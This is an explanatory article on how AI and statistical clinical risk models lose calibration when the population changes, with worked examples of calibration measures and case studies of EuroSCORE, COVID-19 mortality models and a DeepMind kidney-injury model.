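# Confident wrong answers from AI when the training data does not match the people served

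## What calibration is and how a change of population breaks it

Calibration is how closely a prediction system's confidence in its answers matches how often those answers are right. Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce a confidence figure. A surgical risk score gives each patient a probability of dying after the operation, and a chatbot will give a confidence level for a diagnosis when asked. Doctors and patients act on these figures, so it matters whether "80%" means that about 80 cases in 100 turn out as predicted.

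Developers build these systems from past cases, called the training data, but hospitals use them on other people, who may live in another country, attend a different kind of clinic or fall ill ten years later. The confidence figures can then stop matching actual outcomes, and users can't see this on the screen because the system still displays 80%. Medical statisticians study this problem by testing finished models on patients from another place or time, which they call external validation. Machine-learning researchers use the terms dataset shift and distribution shift when the cases a system is used on differ from its training data.

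### Confidence, accuracy and discrimination

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define confidence as the probability that the system's chosen answer is correct. Their illustration is the usual one: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. Perfect calibration asks for this at every level of confidence:

P(answer is correct, given confidence p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

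Medical statisticians mostly apply the same idea to the risk of a single event, such as death within 30 days. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 should have the event. The two versions are compatible, since a predicted risk of 3% is the same as 97% confidence in the answer "no event". But overconfidence has a slightly different meaning in each. For answers, it means that confidence is higher than the share of answers that are right, which Guo and colleagues found in the image-recognising neural networks of their day. For risks, it means that predictions are closer to 0% or 100% than the facts support, or that they are consistently too high.

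Calibration is different from accuracy. A system that is right 90% of the time but always reports 99% confidence is accurate and overconfident. If it were right only 60% of the time and always reported 60% confidence, it would be perfectly calibrated but might be of little use.

Discrimination is a separate property. It is how well a model ranks patients who have the event above patients who do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). Across all possible pairs of one patient with the event and one without, the AUC is the share in which the patient with the event has the higher score, with ties counting half. If two patients with the event score 0.9 and 0.4 and two without it score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

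The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC was 0.91 in a test on 894 women. Dividing all of its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then appear to need no advanced surgery.

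The difference between discrimination and calibration can affect who gets treated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that researchers had tested on two million patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and good calibration. NICE Framingham had a slightly better AUC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. A health service that chose by AUC alone would have picked NICE Framingham and selected nearly twice as many men for treatment. Systematic reviews nevertheless find that researchers assess calibration far less often than discrimination.

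### Measures of calibration

The reliability diagram, or calibration plot, is the most informative tool. An analyst sorts the predictions into groups of similar size or similar confidence, then plots each group's average prediction on the horizontal axis and the observed share (events divided by patients, or right answers divided by answers) on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal are well calibrated. If 50 patients have an average predicted risk of 30% and 15 of them have the event, their point lies on the diagonal at 30%. If only 9 do, the point drops to 18%, and the model has overestimated risk for that group. Many statisticians draw a smooth curve instead of grouped points. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many cases each point represents, so a point far from the diagonal may represent half the patients or only six. One suggested minimum for a precise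 curve is 200 patients with the event and 200 without.

A single number is easier to report. The simplest is the observed-to-expected ratio (O:E), where y is 1 for a patient who had the event and 0 otherwise, and p is the predicted risk:

O:E = Σ y / Σ p

If 200 patients have predicted risks that add up to 20 deaths and 12 die, the ratio of observed to predicted deaths is 0.6, so the model overestimated risk on average. A ratio of 1 is only weak evidence that the model is well calibrated, because risks that are too high for some patients and too low for others can cancel out.

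The calibration slope picks up one form of that cancelling. It works on log-odds, where the odds are the chance of an event divided by the chance of its absence. The analyst fits the observed outcomes to the model's own predictions:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

The slope, b, is ideally 1. If it is below 1, the predictions lie too close to 0 and 1. With b = 0.5 and a = 0, patients given a risk of 90% (odds of 9) have a true risk of 75% (odds of 3), and patients given 10% have a true risk of 25%. If the two groups are equally large, the O:E ratio is exactly 1 despite these errors. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, cite a model of death from COVID-19 that researchers tested in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. Its pooled slope was 0.50 and its pooled O:E ratio was 0.65, although its AUC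 was a respectable 0.77.

A slope below 1 can also result from overfitting, so it does not prove that the population has changed. An overfitted model is too complex for the amount of training data and picks up noise along with real patterns. Its predictions are then too extreme for any new patients, including patients from the same hospital.

Machine-learning papers mostly report the expected calibration error (ECE), which condenses the reliability diagram into one figure. For each group k, one takes the gap between the average confidence f and the observed share o, ignores its sign, and weights it by the group's share of all n cases:

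ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |fₖ − oₖ|

Suppose a system gives 600 answers with an average confidence of 90% and gets 85% of them right. It gives another 400 answers with an average confidence of 60% and gets 50% of them right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, or seven percentage points.

The ECE depends on how the predictions are grouped. Suppose 100 patients have a predicted risk of 60% and 80 of them fall ill, while another 100 have a predicted risk of 80% and 60 of them fall ill. If all predictions above 50% form one group, the average prediction and the observed share are both 70%, so the ECE is zero. If the two sets of patients are grouped separately, it is 0.20. Finer groups can instead overstate the error, because with few cases in each, chance alone produces gaps. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated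 model on samples of 200 cases with the customary 15 groups of equal width, and the ECE systematically came out well above zero. In a simulation by Van Calster and colleagues for their 2024 guidance, a model that used the true probabilities had an average ECE of 0.033 on samples of 1,000, so an ECE of 0.03 can be pure noise. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) also notes that the ranking of models depends on which variant of the ECE is used.

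The averaging is the more serious weakness for anyone worried about confident mistakes. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 answers are perfectly calibrated, and the other 20 have 99% confidence but only 10 of them are right. Those 20 add 0.02 × 0.49 to the ECE, about one percentage point, and most readers would consider the total excellent. The maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any group, would be 0.49.

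Even that measure fails if the mistakes are concentrated in a small group of patients whose answers get the same confidence as everyone else's. If a system gives 95% confidence to each of 1,000 answers and gets 950 right, the ECE and the maximum calibration error are both zero. Yet 950 of those answers might be about ordinary patients, with 931 (98%) right, and the other 50 about patients of a kind rare in the training data, with only 19 (38%) right. Grouping the answers by confidence cannot separate the two kinds of patient, because both get the same confidence. The answers have to be grouped by kind of patient. In the 2019 paper, Van Calster and colleagues use the term "strong calibration" only for predictions that are correct for every combination of inputs, and they consider it a utopian goal.

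### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

The Brier score avoids groups altogether. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

If three patients have predicted risks of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, and only the first has the event, the Brier score is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.36) / 3, or about 0.14. A lower score is better.

The Brier score is strictly proper. A scoring rule is proper if, on average, no other forecast scores better than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other forecast scores worse. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, shows that if the true probability is q, a forecast of p adds (p − q)² to the minimum expected score. With a true risk of 80%, a forecast of 80% has an expected Brier score of 0.16, and a forecast of 100% has 0.20. The absolute difference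 between p and y lacks this property, though it looks just as sensible. Under that measure, the 80% forecast has an expected score of 0.32 and the 100% forecast only 0.20, so a developer who tuned a system on it would train the system to exaggerate. Logarithmic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, is also strictly proper and penalizes confident errors much more heavily. A wrong answer at 99% receives a penalty of 4.6, against 0.9 for a wrong answer at 60%.

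The Brier score is proper, but it reflects discrimination as well as calibration, and it depends heavily on how common the event is. A model that gives every patient the average risk scores 0.25 when half the patients have the event and 0.09 when a tenth do, though it is equally uninformative in both populations. Hoessly therefore advises comparing Brier scores only within one population.

### Prevalence shift: how 80% becomes 25%

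In a prevalence shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but cases with the outcome look the same as before, and so do cases without it. Machine-learning papers call this label shift or prior probability shift. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) uses the example of a disease that produces similar symptoms however widely it has spread. A model that was well calibrated before such a shift is miscalibrated afterwards, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the error.

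Consider a model with good calibration in a hospital where 20% of patients are ill. For patients with a certain finding on a scan, it gives an 80% probability of illness. A clinic where 2% of patients are ill then starts to use it. Bayes' rule is simplest in odds:

odds with the finding = odds without it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the finding is among ill patients than among well ones. In the hospital, the odds of illness are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 before anyone looks at the scan and 0.80 / 0.20 = 4 with the finding, so the likelihood ratio is 4 / 0.25 = 16. It is still 16 in the clinic, because ill patients look the same in both places, and so do well patients. But the odds before the scan are only 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.0204, in the clinic. Multiplying by 16 gives odds of 0.327, which is a probability of 0.327 / 1.327, or 24.6%.

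Counting patients gives the same result. Suppose the finding occurs in 32% of ill patients and 2% of well ones, a ratio of 16. Among 1,000 hospital patients, 200 are ill and 64 of these have the finding, while 800 are well and 16 of these have it. So 64 of the 80 patients with the finding are ill, or 80%. Among 10,000 clinic patients, 200 are also ill and 64 of these have the finding, but 9,800 are well and 196 of these have it. So 64 of the 260 patients with the finding are ill, or about 25%.

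The AUC is the same in the hospital and the clinic because it is calculated from pairs of one ill patient and one well patient, and the number of well patients does not affect how such a pair compares. In 31.4% of pairs, only the ill patient has the finding, so the order is right. In 1.4%, only the well patient has it, so the order is wrong. The remaining 67.3% are ties and count half, which gives an AUC of 0.65 in both settings. Correcting the probabilities does not change the AUC either, since it keeps the patients in the same order. Tasche (2025) states the general result in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* and infers from it that if the true AUC differs between two settings, the change between them cannot be a pure prevalence shift.

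The other measures are less predictable. This model gives patients without the finding 14.8%, which is correct for the hospital, but the correct figure for the clinic is 1.4%.

| | Hospital, 20% ill | Clinic, 2% ill, uncorrected | Clinic, after Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk with the finding | 80% | 80% | 24.6% |
| Share ill among those with the finding | 80% | 24.6% | 24.6% |
| O:E ratio | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
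| Calibration slope | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| ECE (by predicted risk) | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.129 | 0.044 | 0.018 |
| Accuracy, calling risks above 50% "ill" | 84.8% | 96.7% | 98.0% |

In the clinic, the uncorrected model predicts about eight times as many ill patients as there are, and three of every four patients it labels ill are well. Yet its accuracy rises by 12 percentage points and its Brier score falls to a third of its previous value, only because well patients are plentiful and easy to predict. Predicting a 2% risk for every clinic patient would give an even better Brier score, 0.020. The calibration slope stays at 1 because the shift changes every patient's log-odds by the same amount. Of the single-number measures in the table, only the O:E ratio and the ECE reveal the problem.

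The correction requires only the clinic's prevalence, not the outcomes of individual clinic patients. But Tasche stresses that knowing the prevalence is not enough, because many different adjustments produce the right average. Multiplying all of the model's risks by 0.12, for example, would bring the average to 2% and the O:E ratio to 1, but it would give patients with the finding the wrong risk, 9.7%. Bayes' rule gives the right answer here because patients of each kind look the same in both places, so using it requires grounds for believing that they do.

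In experiments with medical image classifiers, *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) reports that calibration error generally grew with the gap in prevalence between development and use.

### Covariate shift

In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the chance of the outcome for any given input stays the same. A clinic may see older patients than the hospital where the model was built, but a 75-year-old with a certain blood pressure has the same risk in both. Tasche calls this kind of shift "rather benign in principle", since a model that gives the correct risk for each input needs no correction. In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2024) proves that such a model stays calibrated, provided the new setting contains no kind of patient that was absent from the old one.

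Both conditions are hard to meet. The system described earlier, with 95% confidence in every answer, had an ECE of zero because patients of the rare kind made up 5% of the total. In a clinic where they made up half, with nothing else changed, it would be right 68% of the time at 95% confidence. This pure covariate shift breaks the calibration because the calibration held only as an average over a particular mix of patients. Training data can also lack a kind of patient altogether. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) gives the example of a heart-failure model built only on men. A standard remedy for covariate shift is to give extra weight to under-represented patients, but that cannot help here because the data include no women.

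A covariate shift can change the AUC even when every predicted risk is correct. If the new patients resemble one another more closely, their risks lie closer together and are harder to rank, so the AUC falls. The fall may be due more to the patients than to the model.

Van Amsterdam ties the two patterns to the direction of cause and effect. When the mix of patients changes, models that forecast an outcome from its causes, such as a heart attack from age and cholesterol, should keep their calibration, but their AUC should rise or fall. Models that infer a disease from its effects, such as pneumonia from fever, should keep their AUC and lose calibration. Data from 1,170 published tests of cardiovascular models agree with the prediction about AUC. The change in AUC varied about eight times as much for forecasting models as for diagnostic ones. However, only 11 of the 342 models were diagnostic,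 and the data contained no calibration figures, so the prediction about calibration remains untested there. Many diagnostic models also use age, which is not a symptom, so in practice models rarely fit neatly into one type.

### Relationship shift and changes in measurement

In a relationship shift, the chance of the outcome for the same inputs is different in the new setting. A prevalence shift does this too, but one number describes the change. Other relationship shifts may raise the risk for some patients and lower it for others, which can worsen both calibration and AUC. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) uses artificial examples to contrast relationship shift with covariate shift. In one example of covariate shift, the new setting has more of the cases that were already uncertain. Another example shows a relationship shift, where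 cases that used to be clear-cut become uncertain although their inputs look the same, so a classifier that was optimal before is now wrong more often than its confidence implies.

Better treatment can make a model overestimate the risk of death, because a patient with the same test results is now more likely to survive. A successful model can also make its own predictions too high for high-risk patients if doctors use its warnings to prevent deaths among them.

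The way researchers select training cases can also cause the shift, and small details of the selection matter. Dockès and colleagues imagine a model that estimates tumour volume from scans taken with a contrast agent. If the researchers discard noisy images, the mix of images changes, but a given image still implies the same tumour volume, so this is a covariate shift. But if patients who received a low dose of the agent are less likely to enter the data, a given brightness corresponds to a different tumour size in the training data than in the clinic. The model then learns the wrong relation between brightness and size, and collecting more data in the same way won't correct it.

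A change in measurement has the same effect even when the patients stay the same. Suppose a model adds 1 to the log-odds of disease for each unit of some blood marker, and a new laboratory kit reads half a unit too high. Every patient's predicted odds go up by a factor of 1.65, so someone whose correct risk is 20% gets a prediction of 29%. Van Calster and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that even measuring predictors under a stricter protocol than in the training data may make a model perform worse, because the model was fitted to the less careful measurements. A model stays calibrated only if the new readings mean the same as the old ones, or if someone converts them first.

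The meaning of the outcome can also change. When seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, all seven agreed on only 52. A model trained on one radiologist's labels may therefore look miscalibrated when tested against another's, even with the same patients and images, and it is then unclear whether the model is at fault.

In practice, these changes occur together, and correcting for prevalence alone can make calibration worse. The 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues describes a model for blocked coronary arteries in patients with chest pain. Its developers used data from 18 European and American centres, where 31% of patients had the condition. In a later test in Innsbruck, 44% had it. The model's risk estimates there were too high on average and too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.63, whereas a change in prevalence alone would have made them too low. Correcting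 for the higher prevalence with Bayes' rule would therefore have raised estimates that were already too high. Re-estimating the model's coefficients from the Innsbruck patients' outcomes improved the calibration.

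## Surgical risk scores that overstated deaths more each year

EuroSCORE, the European System for Cardiac Operative Risk Evaluation, estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Its developers fitted it to data from 128 centres in eight European countries and published it in 1999. It uses facts known before the operation, such as the patient's age and other illnesses, a recent heart attack, how well the heart pumps and the type of operation. Doctors rely on the percentage it gives to judge whether an operation is worth its risk. Health services rely on the same percentage to compare surgeons and hospitals, since a hospital that accepts sicker patients should expect more deaths.

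### Ten years of heart operations

Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic trends in cardiac surgery*, followed the score through 317,292 operations in the British and Irish heart surgeons' database, from April 2001 to March 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, while mortality had fallen to 2.8%. These averages give the observed-to-expected ratios:

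2001: 4.1 / 5.6 = 0.73

2011: 2.8 / 7.6 = 0.37

Hickey and colleagues report that the ratio of actual to predicted deaths fell from 0.76 to 0.37. The score therefore overstated deaths by about a third at first, and ten years later it predicted 2.7 deaths for every one that occurred. Its AUC moved between 0.79 and 0.85 without a steady decline, so anyone who checked only the AUC would have found nothing wrong.

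The predictions rose because the patients were higher-risk. Their average age rose from 64.6 to 67.2, more of them had recently had a heart attack, and the share who needed only a coronary bypass, one of the safer heart operations, fell from 67.5% to 51.2%. EuroSCORE added risk for all of this, using weights from the 1990s. Mortality fell because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare improved. Hickey and colleagues suggest that this progress may also have made surgeons more willing to operate on high-risk patients. If so, the same progress that reduced deaths also raised the predictions.

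The change in patients was a covariate shift, and alone it would have done little harm. If the ratio of actual to predicted deaths had stayed at 0.73, a predicted 7.6% would have meant mortality of about 5.6%. Actual mortality was half that. The relationship shift was therefore large. On average, a patient with a given score in 2011 was about half as likely to die as a patient with the same score in 2001.

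The overstated scores made weak hospitals look good. In 2011, a hospital whose patients died at twice the national rate for their scores would have had a ratio of actual to predicted deaths of 0.74, and so would have appeared to prevent about a quarter of the expected deaths. The scores also misled older patients about their chances of survival. *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, which covers the United Kingdom up to 2016, reports that the average score of patients in their seventies rose from 7.9% to 10.6% while their mortality fell from 5.1% to 3.0%. Their ratio fell from 0.65 to 0.28.

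### Logistic recalibration

The usual repair is logistic recalibration. It takes the equation that statisticians use to measure the calibration slope and turns it into a correction. An analyst fits two numbers, a and b, to recent patients whose outcomes are known, and then replaces each prediction with a corrected one:

corrected log-odds = a + b × log-odds of the original prediction

The simplest version fixes b at 1 and estimates only the intercept, a, which multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, e^a. Estimating both also changes the spread of the predictions, and a value of b below 1 pulls them away from 0% and 100%. The AUC stays the same as long as b is positive.

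For EuroSCORE in 2011, the averages give a rough value for the factor:

odds of the observed mortality = 0.028 / 0.972 = 0.0288

odds of the average prediction = 0.076 / 0.924 = 0.0823

factor = 0.0288 / 0.0823 = 0.35

A stated risk of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 0.35 gives 0.0875, which is a risk of 0.0875 / 1.0875, or about 8%.

This is approximate partly because it starts from averages, and multiplying each patient's odds by a factor does not multiply the odds of the average risk by the same factor. For example, if 80% of patients have a predicted risk of 3% and the other 20% have 26%, the average is also 7.6%. A factor of 0.35 lowers their risks to 1.1% and 11.0%, and the new average is 3.0% instead of 2.8%. The right factor for these patients is about 0.32, which turns a stated 20% into 7.4%. Statistical software avoids the problem by estimating *a* from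 individual patients' data.

A single correction factor also assumes that progress reduced everyone's odds of death in the same proportion. In *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013) found that the extra risk of an urgent operation stayed fairly stable, but poor function of the left ventricle and surgery on the aorta in the chest came to carry less risk than a fixed model assigned to them. A uniform correction would still leave predictions for aortic patients too high relative to those for urgent patients. Fixing this requires new weights for the individual risk factors.

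EuroSCORE's developers built a new model, EuroSCORE II, using data from 22,381 patients in 43 countries. Nashef, Roques and colleagues introduced it in 2012 and reported that predicted mortality was 3.95% and observed mortality 4.18% in 5,553 patients set aside for testing. Dutch hospitals then used it on a different population. In *Dynamics in cardiac surgery*, van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2023) checked it on all 103,404 Dutch heart operations from 2013 to 2019 and found that it overestimated mortality throughout, with quarterly ratios of observed to predicted deaths between 0.50 and 0.95. Its performance did not clearly worsen over those years, so it seems to have overestimated risk in Dutch hospitals from the beginning. The calibration slope stayed close to 1, which suggests that correcting the intercept would have removed most of the error.

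### Whether more flexible models age better

EuroSCORE is a regression model, which adds up a fixed weight for each risk factor. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) compared this kind of model with more flexible ones in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*. They used 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals to build seven models that predict which patients will develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, during their stay. The seven included several regressions, a neural network, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They then tested each model on admissions from each of the next nine years.

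The AUCs stayed at roughly 0.75. Kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions, and all seven models overestimated the risk. The fall alone would give a ratio of observed to predicted cases of 0.81 for any model whose average prediction stayed at 7.7%. The overestimation grew over the years only in the regressions, and remained small and stable in the random forest and the neural network. The types of model diverged in calibration when the links between risk factors and kidney injury changed.

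*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017), a thesis that also covers deaths within 30 days of admission, reports that one regression, with a penalty that keeps the weights small, drifted about as little as the random forest. It would therefore be too simple to conclude that machine learning resists drift. Both outcomes also come from a single health system.

Calibration can drift without making decisions worse. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict delirium, sepsis and kidney injury at two German hospitals and tested them on data from the following three or four years. The AUCs were stable. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis but not for kidney injury, and even where it shifted, the researchers found no loss of net benefit, a measure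 that credits correct alarms and subtracts a penalty for false ones. These systems raise an alarm above a threshold, so an error in the percentage matters only if it moves a patient across that threshold. A patient who is told "20%" before surgery receives the percentage itself, so any error in it reaches them.

### COVID-19 models in new countries

During the COVID-19 pandemic, models had to cope with new countries and rapidly changing treatment together. One of them, the Wang clinical model, predicts death in hospital from age, a history of high blood pressure and a history of heart disease. Its developers built it on patients in Wuhan, where its AUC was 0.88. de Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, ran the 24-cohort test mentioned earlier, in which its AUC fell to 0.77. They also tested seven other models and scores,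 and the table compares four of the eight:

| Model | AUC | O:E ratio | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang clinical model | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Xie model | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| Hu model | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| 4C Mortality Score | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1.22 |

The Xie model predicted almost exactly the right number of deaths overall, but its risks were too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. Accuracy also varied widely between places, which the pooled figures don't show. For the Wang model, the ratio of observed to predicted deaths in a new hospital or country could be anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89, so a new user could not have known whether its risks would be too high or too low. Mortality in the data ranged from under 4% at one Brazilian hospital to 47% at Tongji Hospital in China, so no single intercept can suit both.

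The Wang model's ratio of 0.65 may partly reflect an error in its estimated intercept rather than its patients. Its developers had not published the intercept, so de Jong and colleagues approximated it from a nomogram, a chart for reading off risks by hand. An error in the intercept would shift every prediction and distort the ratio. It could not produce the slope of 0.50, because a constant shift in log-odds does not change the slope. De Jong and colleagues name overfitting as a possible cause of the low slopes.

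Correcting a slope of 0.50 means taking the square root of each patient's odds and then multiplying by a factor for the intercept. Suppose the factor is 0.6. A predicted risk of 90% has odds of 9, which become 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, or a risk of 64%. A predicted risk of 50% becomes 38%. But a predicted risk of 10% rises to 17%, even though the model overestimates deaths on average. Correcting only the intercept would have lowered that patient's predicted risk and made the error worse.

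The 4C Mortality Score, developed on data from 260 British hospitals, was better calibrated in Britain than in Colombia. *Prospective validation of the 4C prognostic models for adults hospitalised with COVID-19* covers 76,588 patients in Britain's second wave and reports a calibration slope of 1.09 and no need for recalibration. *Validation of CURB-65, CRB-65, NEWS2, qSOFA, and 4C scores for predicting mortality* reports that in Colombia the score overestimated mortality for patients with intermediate and high scores. Calibration there was especially poor after doctors began to give corticosteroids, which were not yet routine when the British researchers collected the data used to develop the score.

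### Recent models with the same problem

New drugs may also have made the International IgA Nephropathy Prediction Tool out of date. It estimates the risk that people with IgA nephropathy, a chronic kidney disease, will lose half of their kidney function or reach kidney failure. The median biopsy date in its training data was 2006. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Novel therapies improve prognosis of IgAN*, tested it on 677 patients in Beijing who had received newer drugs. The AUC was about 0.74, the slope was about 0.50, and the five-year predictions differed from the observed risk by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, mostly because they were too high.

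Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that the drugs work. That may be right, but how they selected patients could explain some of the gap. The study included only patients who started one of the drugs and then had at least another year of kidney measurements, and half of them started more than 1.4 years after their biopsy. People whose kidneys failed early were therefore less likely to enter the study, which lowers the observed risk whether or not the drugs help.

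A thyroid cancer model from October 2026 shows a wider gap between how well it ranked patients and how accurately it estimated their risk. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, trained a random forest in Nanjing to predict which cancers would stop responding to radioactive iodine. At a second hospital, its AUC was 0.892, but its slope was 0.304 and its ratio 0.61. The 43 patients in the high-risk group had an average predicted risk of 68%, but only 16 of them (37%) had the outcome. The model's Brier score was 0.144, which is worse than the 0.126 it would have scored by giving every patient a risk of 15%, the rate in the training data.

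A change in prevalence cannot explain this, since about 15% of patients had the outcome at both hospitals. The mix of patients did differ, as a TERT promoter mutation that weighs heavily in the model occurred in 24% of patients at the second hospital and under 8% of the training patients. But the slope was only 0.366 even in Nanjing patients whom the researchers had held back for testing, and there the model predicted less than half the number of cases that occurred. With 32 cases in the training data, overfitting is the more likely reason for the extreme predictions, and the change of hospital then turned underestimation into overestimation.

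Old models can also be too optimistic. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis*, tested two established models of lung inflammation after radiotherapy on 580 patients who had received modern treatment, and both underestimated the risk. They then built their own model. At a second hospital, it ranked patients about as well as before, but it overestimated the risk so much that the odds had to be multiplied by about 0.35. EuroSCORE happened to need the same correction after a decade of drift, while this model needed it after only a change of hospital.

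### Predictions that change what happens

A risk model's predictions can become wrong because doctors act on them. Suppose a model correctly gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk of death under ordinary care. Doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk, so 100 patients die instead of 200. The observed-to-expected ratio is 0.5, so the model looks badly calibrated, even though its warnings saved 100 lives. Van Calster and colleagues point out that nobody can observe what would have happened to these patients without the treatment.

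Recalibrating a risk model on the outcomes of treated patients can do harm. Suppose a treatment lowers the risk of death from 20% to 10%. The recalibrated model would then give similar patients a risk of 10%. If the hospital offers the treatment only above 15%, the next 1,000 patients would not get it, and 200 of them would die. The 10% figure is correct for patients who get the treatment, but doctors would read it as the risk without treatment.

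Some of the fall in deaths after heart surgery may have happened because surgical teams took extra care with patients who had high scores. Death rates alone cannot show whether this happened or care improved for everyone. Using a risk score can also change the data entered into it. Doctors who have to fill one in may record illnesses they used to leave out, which raises the average prediction even though the patients are no sicker.

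One solution is a model that predicts each patient's risk both with and without the treatment. De Jong and colleagues consider this more useful for allocating intensive care than a single risk of death, because the patients at highest risk are not necessarily those who would benefit most. Such a model is harder to build because it requires a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect, which may differ between kinds of patients. At a minimum, a hospital that recalibrates its model needs to know which patients received treatment because of the model's predictions.

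### How often to update, and on how many deaths

Frequent updates keep up with drift, but each one then rests on fewer events. A rule of thumb gives the uncertainty in an observed-to-expected ratio. To get an approximate 95% range, divide and multiply the ratio by

exp(1.96 / √number of events)

With 100 deaths, this factor is 1.22, so a ratio of 0.80 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.98. With the 18 cases in the second thyroid hospital, the factor is 1.59, so the ratio of 0.61 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.97.

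*Factors Associated with Hospital Length of Stay After Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting* (September 2026) reports data from a single centre where EuroSCORE II predicted 30.6 deaths and 44 patients died, a ratio of 1.44 with a range of 1.05 to 1.93. The score fairly clearly understated deaths there, the opposite of the Dutch error, but the size of the error is uncertain. The calibration slope was 1.01, with a range of 0.66 to 1.35, so the predictions could be clearly too extreme or clearly too cautious. Correcting the slope on so few deaths might only add noise.

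A single hospital that performs 1,000 heart operations a year with a mortality of 3% needs more than three years to collect 100 deaths, enough for a reasonably precise correction. EuroSCORE's ratio fell by about 7% a year between 2001 and 2011, or about a fifth in three years, so by then the drift can be as large as the remaining uncertainty. Pooling data from several hospitals shortens the wait. Van Dijk and colleagues could check EuroSCORE II every three months because there were an average of 103 deaths per quarter across the Netherlands. However, a national correction may not suit every hospital.

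Statisticians can also limit how much of a model they change. Chen and colleagues used a closed testing procedure, which selects the smallest update that the data justify: none, a new intercept, a new intercept and slope, or new weights for every risk factor. In their 580 patients, updating the two older models improved calibration and barely changed how patients were ranked by risk. With few events, such a procedure will tend to change only the intercept, which is usually the safest choice.

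Davis and colleagues recommend updating when calibration is changing fast, instead of relying only on a yearly or twice-yearly schedule. Hickey and colleagues favour either periodic refitting or dynamic models, which adjust their weights continuously as new operations come in while still drawing on older data. The American counterpart of EuroSCORE, from the Society of Thoracic Surgeons, is already recalibrated continuously, according to *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*. EuroSCORE has been updated much less often. Its website acknowledges calibration drift and says the model was first recalibrated in 2010, eleven years after the original, and needed recalibrating again twelve years later. In July 2026 the home page still listed the third version as "in development".

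## A kidney-injury model trained on veterans who were 94% male

Surgical risk scores became less accurate because care improved after their developers collected the data. A model can also be wrong from the start for a group barely represented in its training data. In 2019, DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, published a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. It built the model from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), about 94% of whom were men.

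Doctors usually diagnose acute kidney injury from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail to remove it. By the time creatinine rises, some of the damage may be permanent, so a two-day warning could be valuable. DeepMind's main model, a recurrent neural network, processed each patient's record in time order and updated its risk estimate every six hours. Its AUC was 0.92. At the alarm threshold DeepMind reported, it predicted 55.8% of all episodes and 90.2% of those that led to dialysis, with two false alarms for every true one.

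The model predicted 44.8% of kidney injuries early in women and 56% in men, a DeepMind spokeswoman told Healthcare IT News. That difference does not prove that the women's predicted risks were wrong. Kidney injury is less common among women in VA hospitals, so their true risks are lower on average. With the same threshold for everyone, the model would probably have caught a smaller share of the injuries in women even if every predicted risk were correct. To find out whether the predictions are worse for women, researchers have to measure calibration and ranking separately for each sex.

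### A rebuilt version in two health systems

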